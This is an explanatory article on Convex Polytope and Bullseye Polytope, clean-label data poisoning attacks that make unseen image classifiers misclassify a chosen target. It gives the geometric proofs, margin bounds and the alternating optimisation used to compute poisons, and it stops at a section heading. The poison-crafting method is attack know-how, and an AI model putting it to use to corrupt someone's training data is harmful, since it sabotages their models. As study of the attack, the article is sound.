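# Convex polytope and bullseye polytope poisoning attacks on unknown image classifiers

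## What is a clean-label poisoning attack, and why is an unknown network hard to poison?

Convex Polytope and Bullseye Polytope are data poisoning attacks on image classifiers. The attacker adds a few slightly altered images to someone else's training data so that the neural network trained on it misclassifies one particular image, which the attacker picked in advance. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2019) introduced Convex Polytope. *Bullseye Polytope* (Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues, 2020) changed the attack's geometry and made it much faster. Both attacks are *clean-label* because every altered image keeps its correct label, and both are meant to work on networks the attacker has never seen.

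Neural networks need many training images, so practitioners scrape them from the web and check them lightly or not at all. An attacker can therefore put doctored images online and wait for a bot to collect them. A clean-label attack must still work when a human labels those images honestly. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, point out that an attacker who controlled the labels could easily succeed by adding the chosen image itself under a wrong label and letting the network memorise it.

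The *target* is the one test image that the attacker wants the network to misclassify. It is unaltered and is not in the training set. A *poison* is a slightly altered training image, and its *base image* is the unaltered original. The *poison class* is the class the poisons truly belong to and the one the attacker wants the network to assign to the target. In the standard experiment of both polytope papers, the target is a photograph of a frog and the poisons are five photographs of ships. The attack succeeds only if the *victim*'s trained network labels the frog a ship, so labeling it a deer counts as a failure.

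### The victim's network and how the victim trains it

A typical image classifier has two parts. The first is the *feature extractor*, written φ, a stack of layers that turns an image into a vector. InceptionV3, one of the networks Shafahi and colleagues attacked, turns each image into 2,048 numbers. These vectors lie in the *feature space*, where images of the same kind of object tend to be near one another if the network is well trained. The second part is a linear classifier, which has a weight vector $w_c$ and a bias $b_c$ for each class $c$. It computes the score $w_c^\top \phi(x) + b_c$ for each class and picks the class with the highest score. The boundary between any two classes is therefore flat in feature space, though it may be very curved in pixel space.

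The victim can train this arrangement in three ways:

- *Linear transfer learning*: the victim takes a feature extractor already trained on some large dataset, freezes it, and trains only the linear classifier on a smaller dataset of its own. This is common in industry where labelled data are scarce.
- *End-to-end fine-tuning*: the victim starts from the same kind of pre-trained extractor but retrains it together with the classifier. The poisons now change the very feature space in which the attacker placed them.
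- *Training from scratch*: the victim starts from random parameters, so there is no pre-trained feature space to aim at.

Zhu and colleagues use "transfer learning" only when the feature extractor is frozen, while Aghakhani and colleagues also use it for fine-tuning. Feature Collision and the two polytope attacks all assume a pre-trained extractor. *MetaPoison* (2020) claims to present the first clean-label attack that succeeds against deep networks trained from scratch. It approximates the victim's whole training process instead of working with feature vectors.

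### What the attacker may and may not do

Poisoning attacks are classified by how much the attacker knows about the victim's network. In the *white-box* setting, the attacker knows the whole network, including its parameters. In the *grey-box* setting, the attacker knows only the architecture. In practice, Zhu and colleagues count a test as grey-box when one of the attacker's own networks has the same architecture as the victim's but was trained from a different random seed. In the *black-box* setting, the attacker knows neither the architecture nor the parameters.

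Other authors define these terms differently. In the survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a black-box attacker typically sends inputs to the victim's model and studies its predictions. The polytope attacker cannot do this. Zhu and colleagues have in mind systems like surveillance cameras and autonomous vehicles, whose models outsiders cannot query.

In this threat model, the attacker adds a few images to the victim's training data. In the standard experiment, these make up five of the 500 fine-tuning images, or 1%. Each pixel may differ from the base image by at most the perturbation budget ε, which Zhu and colleagues set at 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The attacker cannot control the labels, alter the target when the victim classifies it, or query the victim.

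Zhu and colleagues assume that the attacker can collect a training set similar to the one used to train the victim's extractor, and can train *substitute networks* on it to stand in for the unknown network. In their main experiments, Aghakhani and colleagues assume that the attacker has the exact dataset used to train the victim's extractor, but none of the victim's fine-tuning images apart from the poisons. This assumption favors the attacker, and is most plausible when the victim starts from a network pre-trained on a public dataset. Both groups also ran tests with less overlap between the attacker's training data and the data used to train the extractor.

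Clean-label poisoning differs from two better-known attacks that resemble it. An *adversarial example*, also called an evasion attack, is a test image that the attacker perturbs so that a finished network misclassifies it. The attacker must be able to alter that image, and often can't. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2018), a University of Maryland project page on the work of Shafahi and colleagues, gives the example of face recognition at a security gate, where staff can tell people to take off their hats and sunglasses. The paper itself adds the example of a retailer that wants a spam filter to block a competitor's mail. The retailer can't edit the competitor's messages, but it can send its own messages to people whose mail ends up in the filter's training data.

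A *backdoor attack* tampers with training data to teach the network to react to a trigger, such as a small pattern in the corner of an image. The attacker must later add that trigger to any image they want the network to misclassify. Many backdoor attacks also mislabel their training images. Clean-label versions exist, but they still need the trigger at test time, whereas the clean-label poisoning attacks described here don't require any change to the image at test time.

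Zhu and colleagues say that an unknown network is harder to poison than to attack with an adversarial example, because the poisoner cannot query the victim and has to influence a decision boundary that does not exist yet, in a network that will still be adjusting to the poisons. Someone building an adversarial example only has to find a short path across a fixed boundary. With query access, they can even train a substitute that imitates the victim's answers and search for the path there.

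### Feature Collision, and why it works on a known network

Shafahi and colleagues had solved the white-box version in 2018, with an attack now called *Feature Collision* (FC). They assumed an attacker who knows the network and its parameters but not the training data, which is reasonable when so many victims build on the same few published extractors. The attacker takes a base image $x_b$ from the poison class and looks for an image that stays close to it in pixels and yet coincides with the target $x_t$ in feature space:

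$$x_p = \arg\min_{x} \; \|\phi(x)-\phi(x_t)\|^2 + \beta\,\|x-x_b\|^2$$

The first term pulls the poison's features toward the target's, the second keeps the poison looking like its base image, and β sets the balance between them. (Zhu and colleagues instead put a weight μ on the feature term, which gives the same problem with μ = 1/β.) The search alternates between a gradient step that shrinks the feature distance and a step that replaces the current image with a weighted average of itself and the base image. A solution exists because φ is complex and nonlinear, which allows images that look quite different to have nearly the same features.

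Suppose the victim now trains a linear classifier on frozen features. The poison lies among the target's class in feature space but has the poison class's label. To fit that label, training has to rotate the flat decision boundary until the poison is on the poison class's side. The target is right next to the poison, so it ends up on that side too. Training doesn't correct this error because the target is not a training image and doesn't contribute to the loss.

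How near is near enough? Take the poison class and any rival class, and let $w$ and $b$ be the differences between their weight vectors and between their biases. The lead of the poison class over its rival at an image $x$ is $g(x) = w^\top\phi(x) + b$. Then

$$g(x_t) = g(x_p) + w^\top\big(\phi(x_t)-\phi(x_p)\big) \;\ge\; g(x_p) - \|w\|\,\|\phi(x_t)-\phi(x_p)\|$$

so the target falls on the poison's side whenever its feature distance to the poison is smaller than $g(x_p)/\|w\|$. That quantity is the poison's margin, its distance from the boundary. The argument needs a classifier that actually fits the poison. Zhu and colleagues build this into their picture of a "rational victim", who trains until the network overfits the training set because in practice this tends to improve accuracy on new images too.

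The attack is very effective when the feature extractor is frozen. Shafahi and colleagues trained a dog-versus-fish classifier on InceptionV3 features, with 900 training images per class, and ran the attack 1,099 times, each with a different target. A single poison image caused the target to be misclassified every time, with a median confidence of 99.6%. Accuracy on other test images fell from 99.5% by an average of only 0.2 percentage points, too little for a victim to notice. The decision boundary rotated by 23 degrees on average, which fits the explanation above.

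Shafahi and colleagues acknowledge that the perfect score is partly due to the set-up, and they do not expect a 100% success rate in general. The classifier had 2,048 weights to fit 1,801 training examples, so it could fit all of them, including the poison, however awkwardly it was placed.

Even in the white-box setting, the attack works less well when the victim retrains the feature extractor. When Shafahi and colleagues fine-tuned a small AlexNet end to end on CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny images in ten classes, the decision boundary hardly moved and the early layers changed instead. The poison, an altered picture of a frog, had started next to the target, an airplane, in feature space. Because the poison was correctly labelled, training moved it back among the frogs without bringing the target along. Shafahi and colleagues then used about 50 poisons and blended a faint copy of the target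 into each, at up to 30% opacity. This raised the success rate to about 60% for getting a bird classified as a dog, but blending in that much of the target stretches the notion of a clean label.

### Why collisions do not carry over to an unknown network

According to Zhu and colleagues, every clean-label attack before theirs was white-box. But Zhao and colleagues credit StingRay, an attack that Octavian Suciu and colleagues published in 2018, with working across several architectures. However, according to Shafahi and colleagues, StingRay required the attacker's poisons to make up at least 12.5% of every minibatch, the small group of images a network learns from at each training step.

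The obvious way to take Feature Collision into the black-box setting is to collide with the target in many networks at once and hope that the unknown one behaves like the rest. There is some ground for the hope. Work by Florian Tramèr and colleagues in 2017 had found that different models trained on the same data share directions in which a moderate perturbation fools all of them. Zhu and colleagues therefore wrote down an ensemble version of the attack, with $m$ substitute networks and $k$ poisons:

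$$L_{FC} = \sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \frac{\|\phi^{(i)}(x_p^{(j)})-\phi^{(i)}(x_t)\|^2}{\|\phi^{(i)}(x_t)\|^2}$$

Feature extractors differ in the length and scale of their vectors, so the objective divides each distance by the squared length of the target's feature vector to make it relative. Without this denominator, a network that produces large numbers would dominate the sum, and the optimiser would do little to reduce the distances in the other networks.

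This version did poorly, never fooling an unseen network in more than half of the trials. Zhu and colleagues give two explanations.

One reason an unknown network is hard to poison is that images that collide in one network's feature space may not collide in another's. Networks with different architectures, or merely different accuracies, arrange the same images differently. The optimiser reduces the feature-space distance on the substitute networks, but the distance is larger on the victim's network, much as a model does worse on new data than on the data it was fitted to. More substitutes would help, but each takes up memory, which limits how many the attacker can run together.

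If a gap remains between poison and target, closeness alone does not guarantee that the attack succeeds. Zhu and colleagues illustrate this in two dimensions with a linear support vector machine, a classifier that chooses the boundary with the widest margin. Two poisons are nearer to the target than any other training point, but the boundary still passes between them and the target, so the target keeps its true class. This is consistent with the margin inequality, which guarantees success only if the gap is smaller than the poison's margin. A poison deep in another class's region may have hardly any margin.

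The other explanation concerns what the poisons look like. A collision requires every entry of the poison's feature vector to match the target's, which puts hundreds or thousands of constraints on a single image, and each additional substitute adds more. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 adjustable values. Zhu and colleagues' main experiment used 18 substitutes, which would impose 9,000 constraints on those values if each had only 500 features. An ordinary adversarial example is far easier to make, since it only has to raise the score of one class.

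The optimiser then draws the target into the poison image, because that is the one reliable way to make the poison resemble the target in every network. Zhu and colleagues show pictures of hooks that they altered to attack a picture of a fish. One contains a visible fish's tail, and another contains almost an entire fish. A human labeller would notice, and the attack would fail before training begins.

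Both problems come from requiring each poison to match the target by itself. Aghakhani and colleagues point out that the ensemble loss consists of separate objectives, one per poison, so two poisons on opposite sides of the target raise the loss as much as two at the same distance on the same side. But a linear boundary that can separate the target from two poisons on the same side may be unable to do so when they lie on opposite sides. The poisons might therefore be able to stay well away from the target, and look much more like their base images, if their positions are chosen jointly. The group as a whole would then have to meet a condition that still forces every linear classifier that labels the poisons correctly to put the target in their class.

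## Why does surrounding a target with poisons change its label?

The attacker needs the target's feature vector to be a weighted average of the poisons' feature vectors. Zhu and colleagues proved that when this holds, any linear classifier that puts all the poisons in the poison class must also put the target there. They also proved that without this condition, at least one linear classifier can put all the poisons in that class and leave the target out.

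Let $p_1,\dots,p_k$ be the feature vectors of the poisons, $t$ the feature vector of the target, and $L$ the label of the poison class. A *convex combination* of the poisons is a weighted average $c_1p_1+\dots+c_kp_k$ whose weights are non-negative and sum to one. All the convex combinations together make up the *convex hull* of the poisons. Two poisons have a line segment as their hull, three usually have a filled triangle, and any finite number have a convex polytope, from which the attack takes its name. In Proposition 1 of their paper, Zhu and colleagues show that these two statements are equivalent:

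1. Every linear classifier that gives all the poisons the label $L$ also gives the target the label $L$.
2. The target's feature vector $t$ is a convex combination of $p_1,\dots,p_k$.

### If the target is inside the hull

For one rival class, let $g(z) = w^\top z + b$ be the poison class's lead over it at a point $z$ in feature space, where $w$ and $b$ are again the differences between the two classes' weight vectors and biases. The points where this lead is positive form a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. A half-space is convex, meaning that the line segment between any two of its points stays inside it. The classifier labels a point $L$ only if the poison class leads every rival there, so the region labelled $L$ is an intersection of half-spaces. This intersection is also convex, because a segment between two points that lie in every half-space stays inside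 each of them. If the region contains every poison, it therefore contains their whole hull, including the target.

The same thing can be checked by arithmetic. Because the weights sum to one,

$$g(t) = w^\top \sum_j c_j p_j + b = \sum_j c_j\,(w^\top p_j + b) = \sum_j c_j\, g(p_j)$$

The lead at the target is the weighted average of the leads at the poisons, so it is positive if all of those leads are positive. This holds however far the poisons are from the target, as long as their weighted average is the target. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021), which studies a different attack, contains a proof that relies on the same fact, that a half-space classifier is right about the whole convex hull of any set it classifies correctly.

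A small example in two dimensions makes this concrete. Put three poisons at (0,0), (4,0) and (0,4), and the target at (1,1). The target is inside the triangle, with weights 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, since 0.5·(0,0) + 0.25·(4,0) + 0.25·(0,4) = (1,1). Suppose there is only one rival class. Here are three possible classifiers, each given by the lead of the poison class at a point $(x,y)$:

| Lead of the poison class | Poison at (0,0) | Poison at (4,0) | Poison at (0,4) | Target at (1,1) |
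|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 − x − y | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| x + y − 3 | −3 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 3 − y | 3 | 3 | −1 | 2 |

The rule 5 − x − y gives all three poisons the right label, so the target gets that label too. By the formula, the target's lead is 0.5·5 + 0.25·1 + 0.25·1 = 3. The rule x + y − 3 puts the poison at (0,0) in the rival class, and the attack fails. That poison has half the weight, so its deficit of 3 outweighs the other two poisons' leads of 1 each.

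The rule 3 − y also misclassifies the poison at (0,4), yet it still puts the target in the poison class. Misclassifying a poison removes the guarantee that this will happen, but the target's label depends on the weighted average of the leads, and a poison with a small weight can't lower that average much. This is also why it matters how evenly the weights are spread, which is the idea behind Bullseye Polytope.

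### If the target is outside the hull

To prove the converse, it is enough to find, for any target $t$ outside the hull, one linear classifier that labels all the poisons correctly but does not give the target the same label. Let $u$ be the point of the hull nearest to $t$, and let $v = u - t$. Since $t$ is outside the hull, $v$ is nonzero.

Every poison lies at least as far along $v$ as $u$ does, so $v^\top(p_j - u) \ge 0$ for every $j$. If this product were negative for some poison, a short step from $u$ toward that poison would end nearer to the target. Because the hull is convex, the step would stay inside it, so $u$ would not be the hull's nearest point to the target.

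Now draw a boundary at right angles to $v$, halfway between the target and $u$:

$$f(z) = v^\top\!\left(z - \frac{u+t}{2}\right)$$

At the target, $f(t) = -\tfrac12\|v\|^2$, which is negative. At each poison, $f(p_j) = v^\top(p_j-u) + \tfrac12\|v\|^2$, which is at least $\tfrac12\|v\|^2$ and therefore positive. If the poison class has the score $f$ and every rival class has a constant score of 0, the classifier labels all the poisons $L$ and the target something else, so statement 1 is false whenever statement 2 is.

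The proposition is correct, but its published proof needs a small repair, which the halfway point provides. Zhu and colleagues run the boundary through $u$ itself, so at least one poison always scores exactly 0, which is a tie. Their contradiction requires a poison with a strictly negative score. They also write that a certain derivative is 0 and then, one line later, that it is at least 0. Only the weaker claim is true in general, since $u$ is a minimum over the hull and may lie on its edge.

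Removing the triangle's poison at (0,0) shrinks the hull to the segment from (4,0) to (0,4). The target at (1,1) is then outside the hull, and the nearest point of the segment is (2,2). The boundary halfway between the target and that point gives $f = x + y - 3$, the second rule in the table, which scores 1 at both remaining poisons and −1 at the target. A boundary through (2,2) would give $x + y - 4$, and both poisons would score 0.

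Statement 1 matters more to an attacker than its converse. The attacker doesn't know the victim's other training images, its optimiser or when it will stop training, but statement 1 holds for every classifier it describes, whatever those details are. The converse is much weaker as a defence, because it shows only that some linear classifier labels the target correctly, and the victim's training may not arrive at that one. The classifier also has to fit hundreds of other images, and many of the boundaries that could label the target correctly would get some of those wrong.

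### How far outside can the target be?

On a network that the attacker has never seen, the target will probably lie some distance outside the hull. Zhu and colleagues call this distance the *residual*. It is the length of $r = t - \sum_j c_j p_j$, the gap between the target and the weighted average of poisons that is meant to match it. Their two-dimensional illustration of the attack also has a residual, because the target is near the segment between the two poisons but not on it. They note that the attack still succeeds if the residual is "small enough" and the victim labels the poisons as expected, but they don't work out how small it must be.

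The following bound is not in their paper, but it takes only one more line than the proof above. Suppose every poison beats the rival class by a score gap of at least $\gamma > 0$. Then the weighted average of the poisons does so too, and moving from there to the target changes the lead by $w^\top r$, which can't be lower than $-\|w\|\,\|r\|$:

$$g(t) = \sum_j c_j\, g(p_j) + w^\top r \;\ge\; \gamma - \|w\|\,\|r\|$$

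So the target still falls into the poison class whenever its residual is smaller than $\gamma/\|w\|$. With several rivals, this must hold for each one, and if $\gamma$ is the same for all, the rival with the largest $\|w\|$ gives the smallest bound. For a single poison with weight 1, the bound reduces to the margin condition for Feature Collision.

If $\gamma$ is the smallest lead among the poisons, $\gamma/\|w\|$ is the margin of the poison closest to the boundary. Scaling up all the classifier's weights by the same factor leaves this margin unchanged, because $\gamma$ and $\|w\|$ grow together. Training that only makes the victim's scores larger therefore doesn't change how vulnerable it is.

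In the triangle with the rule 5 − x − y, the smallest lead is 1 and $\|w\|$ is √2, so the bound allows a residual of up to about 0.71. A target at (2.3, 2.3), just past the long edge, has a residual of 0.42 and still has a lead of 0.4. At (2.6, 2.6), the residual is 0.85 and the lead is −0.2, so the attack fails. But at (−1, −1), on the other side of the triangle, the residual is 1.41 and the lead is 7. The bound assumes the worst case, where the residual points straight toward the boundary. A residual of the same size in any other direction lowers the lead by less, or raises it.

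### Why a polytope tolerates more error than a single poison

Zhu and colleagues use the residual to argue that Convex Polytope should transfer better than Feature Collision. Suppose an attack succeeds on a given victim whenever the residual is below some distance $\rho$. The target then has to be within $\rho$ of the nearest poison under Feature Collision, but only within $\rho$ of the poisons' convex hull under Convex Polytope. The second region is larger, so Convex Polytope can tolerate larger errors when the poisons move to a new feature space.

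Comparing against a ball around one poison is slightly unfair to Feature Collision, which has one ball per poison because any poison might be the nearest. The argument still holds because every poison is a point of the hull, so the thickened polytope contains all of the balls and the space between them. In the triangle with $\rho = 1$, the three discs have a total area of 9.4, while the thickened triangle's area is 24.8.

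The difference can be even larger in high dimensions. If two poisons in a 512-dimensional feature space are $\rho$ apart, the region within $\rho$ of the segment between them has about ten times the volume of a ball of radius $\rho$. (This calculation and the areas above are not from the paper.) Volume is a rough guide at best, because nobody has shown that the errors between networks are spread evenly over feature space. It is safer to claim only that the distance to the hull is never greater than the distance to the nearest poison, and is often much smaller.

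That comparison assumes both attacks produce the same poisons, but they don't. Feature Collision pulls each poison toward the target, so its nearest one may be very close, while Convex Polytope lets them stay further away. The size of $\rho$ also differs, since it depends on how clearly the victim's classifier puts the poisons in their class. Poisons nearer to the ordinary ships probably have larger leads, which would again favour the polytope, but we can't determine by how much from the geometry alone.

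The group condition also constrains each image less. A collision imposes thousands of constraints on every poison, whereas the convex combination imposes the same number only once, on the whole group. The optimiser can satisfy them by adjusting the pixels of all five poisons and the weights, which may differ from network to network. This count is crude because the perturbation budget limits how far each pixel can move, but it helps explain why Zhu and colleagues found almost no visible trace of the target in their poisons.

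### Does the victim label the poisons correctly?

Everything so far assumes that the victim's classifier gives the poisons their own label. To bring this about, Zhu and colleagues chose training settings that make the victim overfit its 500 fine-tuning images. For a frozen extractor, they used a large learning rate of 0.1.

In practice, the victims still misclassify some poisons. Aghakhani and colleagues measured this for Bullseye Polytope, with the same learning rate and 60 passes over the data. The trained victims put 82.33% of the poisons in the poison class when there were three poisons, 84.45% when there were five, and 88.98% when there were ten.

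We can't tell from an average of 84.45% how many trials met the condition in full. The share could be as high as 84%, if the mistakes were concentrated in a few trials where all five poisons went wrong, or as low as about 22%, if every bad trial had exactly one mislabelled poison. The attack succeeded in 42.5% of trials, which is consistent with either case. Many failures could be due to a mislabelled poison, or most could be due to a residual that was too large.

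The more likely cause is that training stopped before the classifier had fitted every awkward image. The classifier probably had enough capacity, since ResNet18, one of the victim networks, has 512 features, and a linear classifier on 512 features can fit any labelling of 500 points unless the points are arranged in some special way.

Aghakhani and colleagues examined the failed attacks and found that the main cause was other frog images in the victim's training set. When some of these images are close to the target in the victim's feature space, the classifier tends to still classify the target as a frog, and in most of these cases it also classifies a few of the poisons as frogs.

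The margin bound helps to explain this. Suppose the victim labels both a poison $p$ and a nearby frog $s$ correctly, so that $g(p) > 0$ and $g(s) < 0$, where the lead is that of ships over frogs. Then

$$g(p) < g(p) - g(s) = w^\top(p - s) \le \|w\|\,\|p-s\|$$

and the poison's distance from the boundary, $g(p)/\|w\|$, must be smaller than its distance from the frog. A poison in a crowd of frogs can therefore tolerate only a tiny residual, even if the classifier fits it perfectly. This is an inference from the bound, and neither group of researchers measured the margins.

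Poisons can also be labelled correctly without the attack succeeding. When Aghakhani and colleagues reduced the perturbation budget to 0.01, the victim models classified 96.05% of the poisons correctly, but the attack succeeded only 4.5% of the time. Ships that have hardly changed are easy to recognise as ships, but presumably they also stay near normal ships in feature space, too far from the frog to surround it. The attacker needs the poisons to move far in feature space and still be fitted as ships, and these two aims conflict.

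### Is the target ever really inside?

Pictures of this attack that show the target well inside a triangle or pentagon are misleading, because the hull of so few points has no volume in a high-dimensional space. Three points lie in a plane, and five lie in a flat subspace of at most four dimensions. In a 512-dimensional space, that leaves 508 directions in which the target can be offset from the subspace, and it can lie exactly in the hull only if its offset is zero in all of them.

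The optimiser can bring the target closer to the poisons' convex hull in the substitute networks, where it can measure and correct the error, but not in the victim's network. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) notes that, more generally, when a space has more dimensions than there are points, a new point almost never lies in their convex hull.

Even a huge number of points would not be enough to enclose the target. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, ran CIFAR images through a pre-trained ResNet18, kept a random subset of its 512 features, and counted how many test images fell inside the hull of all 50,000 training images. The share inside was 92% with 10 features, 21% with 20, and 0% with 30. They also cite a theorem that, for points drawn uniformly from a $d$-dimensional ball, the number needed to enclose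 a new point grows like $2^{d/2}/d$, which is roughly $10^{74}$ for 512 dimensions. *Over-parameterization* (2022) reports that test samples also fell outside the training hull in image classifiers' learned feature spaces of only 64 dimensions.

If features vary in far fewer directions than their number suggests, the target is easier to enclose only when the features lie in a flat subspace of low dimension. Balestriero and colleagues show with artificial data that a curved one-dimensional set is no easier to enclose than the flat subspace it winds through. And even if the features filled only ten flat dimensions, five poisons would span at most four of them.

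These measurements concern ordinary images that nobody tried to surround, so we can't infer from them how large the residual is for an optimised set of poisons. A point outside a hull can also still be close to it. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021) compares CIFAR-10 with a version with randomly shuffled pixels. The test images are outside the training hull in both cases, but the real images are much closer to it. That comparison is in pixel space, so it is only suggestive here.

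When the attack works on an unseen victim, it is almost certainly because the residual is small, and hardly ever because Proposition 1 applies exactly. The proposition gives the attacker a goal, and the margin bound covers cases where the target falls just outside the polytope. Zhu and colleagues allow for such cases in their method, which aims to put the target "within or at least close to" the polytope. They are less careful in their conclusion, where they say that a linear classifier that overfits the poisoned data is guaranteed to misclassify the target. That is true only if, in the victim's own feature space, the polytope still contains the target or comes close enough to it. Aghakhani and colleagues acknowledge that the condition "will not always hold" in that space.

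The clean ships also help the attacker, because the proof applies to any points the victim classifies as ships, not just poisons. If the victim fits all 50 ship images, the relevant hull is the hull of all 50, including the 45 clean ships. This larger hull contains the hull of the five poisons, so the target is at least as close to it. The gain is probably small, because 50 points span at most 49 dimensions and most ordinary ships are far from a frog.

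High dimension also hurts the defender. The 50 clean frogs span at most 49 dimensions, so they almost never enclose the target. By Proposition 1, some linear classifier can then label every frog correctly and still misclassify the target. If the frogs did enclose the target, a victim that labeled all the frogs correctly would also label the target correctly, whatever the attacker added.

Blum, Hanneke and colleagues (2021), in *Robust learning under clean-label attack*, prove a version of this for a support vector machine on data that a linear boundary separates with a clear margin. The attacker may add only one correctly labelled point. They construct a distribution on which the number of training examples needed to protect against this attack grows exponentially with the dimension. Random points on a high-dimensional sphere are nearly at right angles to one another, so the target has no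 close neighbours in its own class. The attacker can then add a point from the other class that is nearer to the target than any point in the target's own class, which moves the widest-margin boundary to the wrong side of the target.

For 2,048 dimensions, the size of InceptionV3's feature vector, their formula requires more than 230,000 training examples to bring the share of attackable test points down to 5%. For 512 dimensions, the size of ResNet18's, it requires only three, which is too few to matter in practice. The result also comes from a hand-built worst case in which the attacker can place the poison anywhere its true label allows. Someone who poisons images has to reach the right spot in feature space through small pixel changes, on a network they can't see.

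## How are the poisons computed without access to the victim network?

The attacker can't measure the residual in the victim's feature space. Zhu and colleagues therefore have the attacker train $m$ substitute networks and choose poisons that keep the residual small in all of them at once, in the hope that it will also be small in the victim's. Let $t^{(i)}$ and $p_j^{(i)}$ be the feature vectors of the target and of poison $j$ in substitute network $i$. With $k$ poisons, the Convex Polytope objective is to minimise

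$$\frac12\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{\|r^{(i)}\|^2}{\|t^{(i)}\|^2},\qquad\text{where}\quad r^{(i)}=t^{(i)}-\sum_{j=1}^{k}c_j^{(i)}\,p_j^{(i)}$$

under the constraints

$$c_j^{(i)}\ge 0,\qquad \sum_{j} c_j^{(i)}=1,\qquad \|x_p^{(j)}-x_b^{(j)}\|_\infty\le\varepsilon$$

Here $r^{(i)}$ is the residual in network $i$, $x_p^{(j)}$ is the image of poison $j$, and $x_b^{(j)}$ is its base image. The optimiser can change the weights $c_j^{(i)}$ and the poisons' pixels. With five CIFAR-10 poisons and 18 networks, there are 90 weights and 15,360 pixel values.

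The denominator is the same as in ensemble Feature Collision. If the target's vector has length 10 in one network and 100 in another, residuals of 2 and 20 count equally, because each is 20% of the vector's length in its network. Without the division, the second network would account for 99% of the sum.

A relative residual is still only a proxy for the attack's success, which by the margin bound depends on how the residual compares with the poisons' margin in the victim's classifier. The objective can't include that margin because the classifier doesn't exist when the poisons are computed.

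### Separate weights and a hard pixel limit

The attack uses a separate set of weights for each network to combine the poisons' features. The target might lie closest to one ship in ResNet50's feature space and closest to another in GoogLeNet's. Proposition 1 requires only that some set of weights work in the victim's space, so using one set for all the networks would make the problem harder without strengthening the guarantee.

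Zhu and colleagues say that ensemble Feature Collision is the special case of their objective in which every weight equals $1/k$. Aghakhani and colleagues dispute this, and a line of algebra shows that they are right. For a single network, drop the superscripts and write $\bar p$ for the plain average of the poisons' feature vectors. Then

$$\sum_{j=1}^k\|p_j-t\|^2 \;=\; k\,\|\bar p-t\|^2+\sum_{j=1}^k\|p_j-\bar p\|^2$$

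The left side is the Feature Collision loss without its denominator. The first term on the right is the Convex Polytope objective with equal weights, up to a constant factor. The last term measures how spread out the poisons are, which only Feature Collision penalises. For example, two poisons at −3 and 3 on a line, with the target at 0, have a Feature Collision loss of 18 and a Convex Polytope loss of 0.

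The constraint on $x_p^{(j)}$ is the perturbation budget. The subscript ∞ means that it limits the change in each pixel value separately. At ε = 0.1, no value may change by more than about 25 on the usual 0–255 scale. The original Feature Collision attack penalises larger changes to the image more heavily. Convex Polytope has no such penalty, so keeping changes well within the budget does not improve its objective.

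### The alternating scheme

Zhu and colleagues start with the base images as the poisons and with all weights at $1/k$. Their algorithm then repeats three steps, for at most 4,000 rounds:

1. Hold the images fixed and find the best weights for each network separately.
2. Hold the weights fixed and take one gradient step on the images.
3. Clip any pixel that has moved beyond the budget back to its limit.

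The Convex Polytope attack computes the weights with forward-backward splitting, which Goldstein, Studer and Baraniuk (2014) describe in general form in *A Field Guide to Forward-Backward Splitting with a FASTA Implementation*. The method alternates between a gradient step, which lowers the loss but may break the constraints, and a step that restores them. Here, the second step projects the weights onto the *probability simplex*, which means replacing them with the nearest vector whose entries are non-negative and sum to one.

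Let $A$ be the matrix whose columns are the poisons' feature vectors in one network. One update of that network's weights is

$$c \;\leftarrow\; \Pi\Big(c-\alpha A^\top(Ac-t)\Big),\qquad \alpha=\frac{1}{\|A^\top A\|}$$

where Π is the projection and $\|A^\top A\|$ is the largest eigenvalue of $A^\top A$. The vector $Ac-t$ is the residual with its sign reversed. The denominator of the objective has dropped out because it is constant within one network.

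For example, in the triangle from the previous section, the poisons are at (0,0), (4,0) and (0,4), and the target is at (1,1). Equal weights put the average at (1.33, 1.33), which leaves a residual of 0.47. The largest eigenvalue is 16, so α is 1/16, and the gradient step changes the weights from (0.333, 0.333, 0.333) to (0.333, 0.25, 0.25). These sum to only 0.833, so the projection adds the same amount to each. This gives (0.389, 0.306, 0.306) and moves the average to (1.22, 1.22). Each update shrinks the residual by a third, and the weights approach (0.5, 0.25, 0.25), which reproduce the target exactly.

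This inner problem is convex, so any local minimum is a global one. Goldstein and colleagues report that the method converges on such problems whenever the step size is below $2/L$, where $L$ is an upper bound on how fast the gradient can change. For this loss $L$ equals $\|A^\top A\|$, so the published step size, $1/\|A^\top A\|$, is half that threshold. Zhu and colleagues found that the weights converge faster when each round starts from the previous round's weights.

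Aghakhani and colleagues describe the weight update with an extra check that accepts new weights only if they lower the loss. Zhu and colleagues expected the update to take little computation because there are only five weights for each network, but Aghakhani and colleagues found that it took up most of the run time.

The image step works on all the networks together. For poison $j$, the gradient of the objective is

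$$-\sum_{i=1}^m \frac{c_j^{(i)}}{\|t^{(i)}\|^2}\;J^{(i)}\big(x_p^{(j)}\big)^{\!\top} r^{(i)}$$

where $J^{(i)}$ is the matrix of rates at which the features respond to each pixel. Moving against this gradient shifts the poison's features roughly along the residual, so that the weighted average comes closer to the target. The poison itself need not come closer. How strongly a network pulls on a poison depends on the poison's weight there, and a poison with weight zero in one network gets no pull from it. A network whose residual has reached zero doesn't pull on any of the images, which is the behaviour that Bullseye Polytope changes.

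Because the weights are already at their best values, this is also, by the envelope theorem, the gradient of the squared relative distance from the target to the convex hull, as long as the best weights are unique. The scheme can therefore be seen as ordinary gradient descent on the distance to the polytope, with the weight step measuring that distance.

Computing this gradient means running the poisons forward and backward through all $m$ networks, so Zhu and colleagues take only one step before they update the weights again. They use Adam, an optimiser that averages gradients over recent steps, because the loss on the victim networks fluctuated a lot without averaging. They also keep the full value of each pixel's gradient. Many methods for making adversarial examples keep only the sign, but signs can flip back and forth when the steps are already small.

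### Why the method can't promise the best poisons

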